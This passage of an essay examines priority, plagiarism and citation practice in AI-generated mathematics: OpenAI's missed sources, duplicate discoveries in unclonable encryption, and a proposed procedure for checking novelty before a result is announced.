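There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of the 2016 paper and chose to leave it out. The remaining possibility is recklessness, which HHS defines as "indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

OpenAI almost certainly knew of the risk. Google DeepMind's researchers had already written about "subconscious plagiarism", and in its announcement OpenAI expressed respect for the signers of the Leiden Declaration, which describes the problem.

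It is harder to show that OpenAI was indifferent. The law firm Foley notes in *Research Misconduct* that the proposed definition of recklessness was acting "without proper caution despite a known risk". A sloppy search could have met that definition. Under the final wording, someone who makes an honest but poor search has a better defence, because they tried to reduce the risk. Several commenters on the draft asked for examples of the difference between "careless" and "reckless" supervision, but the final definition includes none. Such supervision is close to the situation of someone who publishes a model's work.

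Suppose a developer knows that its model often omits sources, has it write 100 papers, and posts them all without anyone looking for earlier work. That would be reckless under this definition, because the developer knew about the risk and did nothing about it. But only the papers in which the model had taken somebody's idea could count as plagiarism. Proving this might require the developer's training records, so the developer could avoid a finding of misconduct for any of the papers.

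OpenAI did more than this in August. Its manuscript had reference lists and credited several of the earlier ideas, and at least one expert, Yuen, received a write-up before the announcement. These efforts were inadequate, since a simple search was enough to find the missing paper, but they are evidence against indifference. Judging from what is public, OpenAI was careless, but misconduct is unproven. The same omission would be harder to excuse now that OpenAI knows its procedure can miss an easily found source.

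### Rules for authors

Publishers decided fairly early that authors are responsible for text written with AI. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, told authors not to list chatbots as authors because chatbots can't take responsibility for the work. Authors must also be able to assert that their papers contain no plagiarism, including in anything an AI produced. The preprint archive arXiv adopted a similar policy that year, holding authors responsible for plagiarised content and incorrect references even if an AI tool generated them.

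Under such policies, authors can't blame the model for a missing citation. But they can be responsible for a mistake without being guilty of misconduct, and neither policy specifies how thoroughly authors have to search for prior work.

More recent proposals focus on disclosure. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences urgently need to require detailed statements about how authors used AI. Kretschmer's own detailed statement includes that a model reminded him of words he could define but not remember. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University opened every new arXiv paper in two areas of mathematics over five days in September to look for such statements. He also wanted to contact authors politely about their responsibility to report their methods.

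Disclosing that a model found a proof does more to answer OpenAI's question about how the result was produced than to answer Miller's, because readers still don't learn whose ideas the model used.

### Two proofs of the same result, three hours apart

It can also be unclear what counts as an independent discovery. On 23 July 2026, Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Amit Sahai of the University of California, Los Angeles, submitted a new proof in quantum cryptography to arXiv. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, submitted a proof of the same result three hours and 18 minutes later. According to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, neither team knew about the other. Ragavan and Sahai had heard about the problem at the same talk earlier that month, and both teams gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

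The problem was to find an efficient form of "unclonable encryption" that is secure without extra assumptions. Alice encrypts one bit in n quantum bits (qubits). A thief splits the encrypted message in any way between Bob and Charlie, who then learn the key but can't communicate. The encryption is secure if the chance that both recover the bit is barely above 1/2. They can always reach 1/2, because the thief can give everything to Bob and let Charlie guess.

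In the solution, the key gives an instruction for each qubit, either to ignore it or to measure it in one of three ways, called X, Y and Z. Each measurement gives +1 or −1. Alice prepares the qubits so that the results multiply to +1 if her bit is 0 and to −1 if it is 1. There are 4ⁿ − 1 possible keys, because at least one qubit has to be measured. The chance that Bob and Charlie both recover the bit is at most

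1/2 + 1/2 × √(2ⁿ / (4ⁿ − 1)).

This is about 51.6% for 10 qubits and 50.05% for 20.

Ragavan (2026) acknowledges in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates* that the two constructions and proofs are "essentially identical". Ananth and Sahai used about half as many keys, and the teams proved one important lemma differently. The lemma limits the product of two matrices that describe how well Bob and Charlie guess. Ragavan's proof uses the fact that, for about half of all pairs of the scheme's measurements, swapping their order changes a sign, so many terms cancel. Ananth and Sahai's proof uses the fact that the matrices for different measurements are perpendicular in a certain mathematical sense.

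The teams also worked differently. Ragavan let the model's agents work for two hours at a time, checked their progress and pushed them towards a simpler kind of argument. They found a complete proof in the sixth round. Ananth and Sahai used a system built at UCLA that helps models propose and criticise solutions, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*.

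Neither team took anything from the other, so for the purposes of plagiarism the discoveries were independent. *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026), which later merged the two teams' work, also describes their conversations with the model as independent.

But both teams put the same question to the same model. When two people make a discovery separately, Merton would take it as a sign that the field was ready for it. A discovery by two copies of one model mainly shows that this model can solve the problem, and perhaps that anyone with access to it could have done the same. The agreement is also weaker evidence that the proof is correct, because both copies could make the same mistake. The teams' Lean proof of the security claims is much better evidence. Human discoveries aren't completely independent either, because people share teachers and textbooks, but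 no two people have learned exactly the same things.

Priority seems a poor way to divide the credit here. Ananth and colleagues report, in a table in the merged paper, that they used AI to find the approach, develop the proof, write the paper and check for errors, but not to ask the research question. They also guided the model, verified its work and took responsibility for the result. None of these contributions is worth more because one team submitted its paper three hours earlier, so merging the papers was sensible. Ananth wasn't surprised by the overlap, since everybody has access to ChatGPT. If many people can get the same proof from the same model, priority may depend mostly on when each of them asked.

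The scheme wasn't entirely new. Just before posting the paper, Ananth remembered that he had seen it somewhere. Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and several collaborators had published a very similar scheme earlier in the year, but with far fewer keys, too few for such strong security. The new contributions were the larger set of keys and the proof. Broadbent told Scientific American that it felt as if she and her colleagues had handed over the problem "on a silver platter". A citation gives them credit for that work even though they don't have priority for the final theorem.

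### The cost of being told that new work is known

Ananth's memory of the earlier scheme could have led to the opposite mistake. Someone comparing only the two schemes might have decided the result was already known and dropped the paper. Even a one-day delay to sort out the difference would have made Ragavan's paper the first.

A researcher who is wrongly told that a result is known may abandon it, and others may never learn that it existed. If someone else then publishes the result, the researcher may discover the mistake only when that paper appears, too late to be first. Students may be especially vulnerable, because they have less experience in challenging a confident verdict and fewer other results to fall back on. A false claim of novelty is easier to remedy, because the person overlooked can point to the earlier paper and ask for a citation, as Miller did.

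A false dismissal usually isn't misconduct, because the person who made it can claim an honest error or a difference of opinion. It would be different if a reviewer dismissed a paper and then used its ideas without credit, since the HHS definition of misconduct also covers plagiarism committed while reviewing research.

Researchers can lose priority quickly even when nobody has dismissed their work, as happened to a third team working on the encryption problem. In *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption*, Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi (2026) report that in May they had the idea of extending Broadbent's scheme to other sets of keys. By the time they posted their paper, the other two teams had proved strong security. Botteron and colleagues had studied the same scheme as Ragavan but had only partial guarantees for it.

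Their paper still contains other results. For example, they show that a natural way to prove security, which considers only how well Bob and Charlie each guess separately, can never prove a limit below 75% on their joint success. A novelty check that rejected the paper because others had already solved the main problem would have rejected these results too.

Botteron and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5, partly in their free versions, while sponsors paid for Ragavan's access to ChatGPT Pro. Broadbent worries that AI will divide researchers into "haves and have-nots". We can't tell whether a stronger model would have helped the third team finish first, since they did much of the research themselves and may have asked their models different questions.

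## What should be done before a result is called new?

The literature search that led to OpenAI's embarrassment over ten Erdős problems in October 2025 worked very well, and the method is still worth copying. OpenAI's mistake was to present the existing solutions it found as new.

### Using a model to search the literature

In the paper that Bubeck and colleagues published a month later, Sawhney and Sellke explain how they ran the search. For every problem that Bloom's site listed as open, they gave GPT-5 a link or screenshot and the same instruction to look online for a solution or partial progress despite the label. Software sent many queries in parallel, and GPT-5 also filtered the answers before people checked the references.

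The site still listed 685 problems as open at the end of that month, so the search settled about one in 70 of them. The search also found partial results for ten others (the first announcement said eleven). Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which GPT-5 invented a reference, though it sometimes overrated partial progress.

A researcher can give a model the whole statement of a problem as a query, which helps when another field uses different words. Nikita Zhivotovskiy of the University of California, Berkeley, describes an example in the same paper. He and four colleagues had proved a theorem about "ratio covers" for sets of points, where each point is a list of d positive numbers. A smaller set of these points is a 32-ratio cover if, for every point in the original set, some point in the smaller set, multiplied by 32, is at least as large in every coordinate. They proved that when the original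 set is convex (it has no dents or gaps), it has a 32-ratio cover of at most 2^(8d) points.

Before the theorem was public, Zhivotovskiy gave it to GPT-5 and asked for similar known results. One of its suggestions was a 2000 paper by the computer scientists Papadimitriou and Yannakakis about optimisation with several goals at once. The proof in that paper does produce ratio covers, known there as approximate Pareto sets, though the paper looked so unrelated that Zhivotovskiy says the suggestion could have been taken for a hallucination. Neither result contains the other, because the older one also works for sets that aren't convex, but its covers grow with the range of the numbers, which doesn't happen in the new theorem. The team then used the connection to extend its theorem to covers with a factor as close to 1 as one likes.

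Someone still has to check that a source answers the question. Problem 1043 concerns polynomials f with leading coefficient 1 and the region of the plane where |f(z)| ≤ 1. For f(z) = z, this region is a disc of radius 1, which casts a shadow of length 2 on every line. The question is whether every such region casts a shadow of length 2 or less on some line. Pommerenke's 1961 comment shows that the answer is no, using a five-armed star from his earlier paper in German. If the star's arms have length 4^(1/5), or about 1.32, some polynomials have regions arbitrarily close to the star. The star's shortest shadow is 1.32 × (1 + cos 36°), or about 2.39. Sawhney and Sellke verified the German proofs themselves, using GPT-5's translation.

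A wrong reference can also be worth pursuing. Timothy Gowers found GPT-5 much better than GPT-4 at locating known results, but GPT-5 Pro once gave him a citation for a paper he couldn't find. When he complained, the model gave the wrong authors' names for a real paper that seems to contain exactly the result he wanted.

Newer systems find more existing solutions, but not all of them. In December 2025, two months after GPT-5's search, Aletheia pointed to published or circulated solutions for five more problems on the same list. People found old solutions to at least two others, problems 397 and 1089, that Aletheia had missed. If all seven problems were on the list in October, GPT-5 had found at most 10 of 17 available solutions, or 59%. The true share is probably lower, because there may be other solutions that nobody has found.

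### A procedure

Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure by comparing results that went through it with results that didn't. The evidence for the following steps comes from individual successes and failures.

1. Write down each claim of novelty separately.
2. Search for equivalent and more general versions of each claim.
3. Run the search separately from the system that produced the result.
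4. Ask specialists before announcing the result.
5. Keep the prompts and logs.
6. Claim only what the search supports.
7. Correct mistakes in public.

OpenAI's sphere-packing manuscript shows why it helps to list a paper's claims separately. The new density ceiling, the limit on the Cohn–Elkies method and the use of the Mellin transform each have a different history. In *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, Miller writes that the first page should have made clearer which ideas came from Cohn and his collaborators and which were new. If OpenAI had listed the Mellin step separately, someone would have had a reason to search the literature for it. ClaimNov's results in the October audit suggest that separating claims also helps prevent new work from being rejected because one part of it is old.

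The list should include the main ideas in a proof as well as the theorem. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) recommends this too. AGMAI is an independent group of nine people, including Gowers and Martin Hairer, who advise AI companies without pay. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, the group asks AI companies to search for ideas related to those in a proof, and to cite the papers that introduced them even if the model found the ideas independently.

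A more general result may already appear in a later version of the same paper. In August 2025 Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a preprint about gradient descent, a method of minimising a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The preprint proves that each step lowers the function by no more than the step before if the step size is at most 1/L, where L measures how sharply the function can curve. GPT-5 Pro took under 18 minutes to prove the same for step sizes up to 1.5/L. The proof was correct, but the second version of the preprint had already proved the result for step sizes up to 1.75/L. Bubeck knew this and had chosen the paper as a test. Someone who had only the first version could easily have announced the improvement as new.

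A search should cover the newest version of every paper the work builds on, look for stronger forms of the statement, and use the vocabulary of neighbouring fields. When a possible source turns up, the searcher has to compare its assumptions and definitions with those of the result. For example, someone who ignored the range of the numbers might have thought Zhivotovskiy's theorem was already known.

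The case of the clique-avoiding codes is the best argument for a separate search. GPT-5's proof of one half of the answer was the same as Alon's, but the model didn't name Alon's paper in that conversation. It had earlier claimed that one of the researchers had asked the question on a website and received an answer, neither of which had happened. A new session did name the right paper, but by then the researchers knew the paper existed, which may have affected how they phrased the question. It makes sense to ask in a fresh session whether the bare statement is known, and to repeat the question with a different model and a different database.

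Google DeepMind's outside experts removed some of Aletheia's apparent discoveries before publication. Yuen received OpenAI's manuscript a couple of days before the August announcement and had no time to read it. A specialist with little time could more easily check a one-page list of claims than a long proof, and the people whose theorems the proof uses are good specialists to ask. Specialists can also keep a new result from being dismissed as already known. OpenAI learned that its Navier–Stokes theorem was new only after it contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge. But First Proof's organisers missed earlier work in their own areas, so asking specialists can't replace a search.

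Logs can rule out some of the sources a model could have taken a result from. Bubeck checked that GPT-5 Pro hadn't searched the web during his test, because it could have found the second version of the preprint there. The DeepMind team used Aletheia's logs in the same way for problem 935. For every result, AGMAI asks companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated computing cost.

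Authors can then describe the search instead of claiming to be first. They might write that on a given date they searched two databases for three statements, asked two specialists and found no earlier proof. This description is less exciting, but it stays true if somebody finds an earlier paper.

The date also matters because a new result can soon become a special case of another. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an OpenAI proof from October 2026 that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had been able to rule out zeros in such a strip before. The timeline in Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* lists a November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which implies the October result because it puts all the relevant zeros at real part 1/2. The October result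 was still new when it appeared.

When a claim turns out to be wrong, a public correction should state what was wrong and name the earlier source. Feng and colleagues did this for problem 935 in a revised version of their paper. Weil deleted his post about the ten Erdős problems, but this did not explain the error to people who had already read it. Uncorrected claims also spread, and some people still credit AlphaEvolve with the first complex scheme of 48 multiplications, despite Kaporin's earlier paper.

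### 722 manuscripts at once

A team can follow these steps for one theorem, but on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given an internal model about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

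OpenAI had consulted AGMAI about the release, and AGMAI had published its recommendations a week earlier. We can compare some of them with what OpenAI did.

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Search for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them | A protocol for citations, and a promise of better citations in future releases |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Both published for ten results |
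| Use a repository that no AI company controls and that records changes | OpenAI's own repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a public change log |
| Put proofs into Lean as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results by 10 October |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Statistics on about 4,000 attempted problems |

The first row matters most for novelty, and OpenAI disclosed very little about it. OpenAI's release announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, doesn't explain who searched for prior work, how they searched or how many of the manuscripts they covered. The promise of better citations in future suggests OpenAI knew the existing ones were incomplete.

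OpenAI records corrections in history.md in the repository. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three for errors, so the withdrawals aren't evidence that any result was already known. A public log is much better than a deleted post because anyone citing a manuscript can see whether it has changed. OpenAI still controls the log, though it says it is exploring alternatives hosted by the mathematical community.

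No result in the release is publicly known to have been in print already. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the results are new, because readers first checked whether the biggest results were correct, and because earlier sources were eventually found for about 30% of the AI solutions on Tao's wiki that had seemed to have none. The October problems were often more prominent than those on Bloom's list. Leech and colleagues report that the apparent proofs include 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI systems. A forgotten solution to one of those is unlikely. A search for earlier sources is more likely to succeed for the other problems in the release and for the intermediate steps of all the proofs.

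OpenAI did warn readers about correctness. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes a note in the repository that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues". A similar label for novelty, like the groupings on Tao's wiki, would take almost no effort. For each manuscript, it could state whether nobody, only a model, or both a model and a specialist had searched for prior work.

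### Is the checking worth an expert's time?

If a specialist needs four hours to check the prior work on one problem, checking all 372 would take about 1,500 hours, or almost nine months of full-time work. At $100 an hour, each check would cost $400, about as much as the computing for one result, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Four hours may be too low, since the DeepMind team found this stage the most arduous part of its project, even with only 13 solutions left.

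Whether a specialist's check is worthwhile depends on how many of the results are likely to be old. The table below is based on two assumptions. An automated search has already found half of the published solutions, and a specialist who then spends four hours on each remaining result catches 80% of the old ones that the search missed.

| Share of results already in print | Share in print after the automated search finds nothing | Specialist hours per false novelty claim prevented |
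|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 15 |
| 10% | 5% | 95 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 1,000 |

Spending fifteen hours to prevent a false claim is reasonable, but spending 1,000 is hard to justify, so specialists should spend most of their theorem-checking time on the obscure problems. For a famous problem, they can do more good by looking at the ideas in the proof, where OpenAI's August manuscript fell short.

However, a prominent mistake does more damage than an obscure one. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* covered the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a new result that leading mathematicians had examined, but still cited Weil's post from seven months earlier as a reason for scrutiny. A company that plans to put a result in a headline has good reason to have it checked carefully, even when an earlier solution is unlikely.

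If the company doesn't search the literature before calling a result new, mathematicians have to do it afterwards, usually without pay. AGMAI puts the responsibility on the companies, and says that a model's inability to meet mathematicians' standards of attribution doesn't excuse a company from doing its best. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding AI-produced results. That money could pay for some of this work, but OpenAI hasn't promised to fund literature searches.

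Looking for earlier proofs matters even when new ones are cheap. If an earlier proof is missed, the mathematician who found it loses credit, and anyone who uses the number of solved problems to judge what AI can do may be misled. Finding the source can also improve the result, as when the paper on Pareto sets led Zhivotovskiy's team to a stronger theorem. Wasted computing is less of a concern. If a proof costs a few hundred dollars, proving a theorem again may take less effort than finding the old paper, and the second proof may be clearer or come with a Lean version. But cheap proofs will probably lead to more duplicates, because several companies can give their models the same list of problems.

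Sharing the results of a search saves other people from repeating it. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, recommends connected and curated repositories and new ways to organise knowledge and track progress. The participants also want the profession to recognise the people who do this work. Bloom's site already does something like this on a small scale. After Sawhney and Sellke reported the ten old solutions there, nobody else needed to look for them.

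Until such repositories exist for most of mathematics, a company that can't check hundreds of results can still publish the proofs, as long as it says it hasn't established whether they are new.
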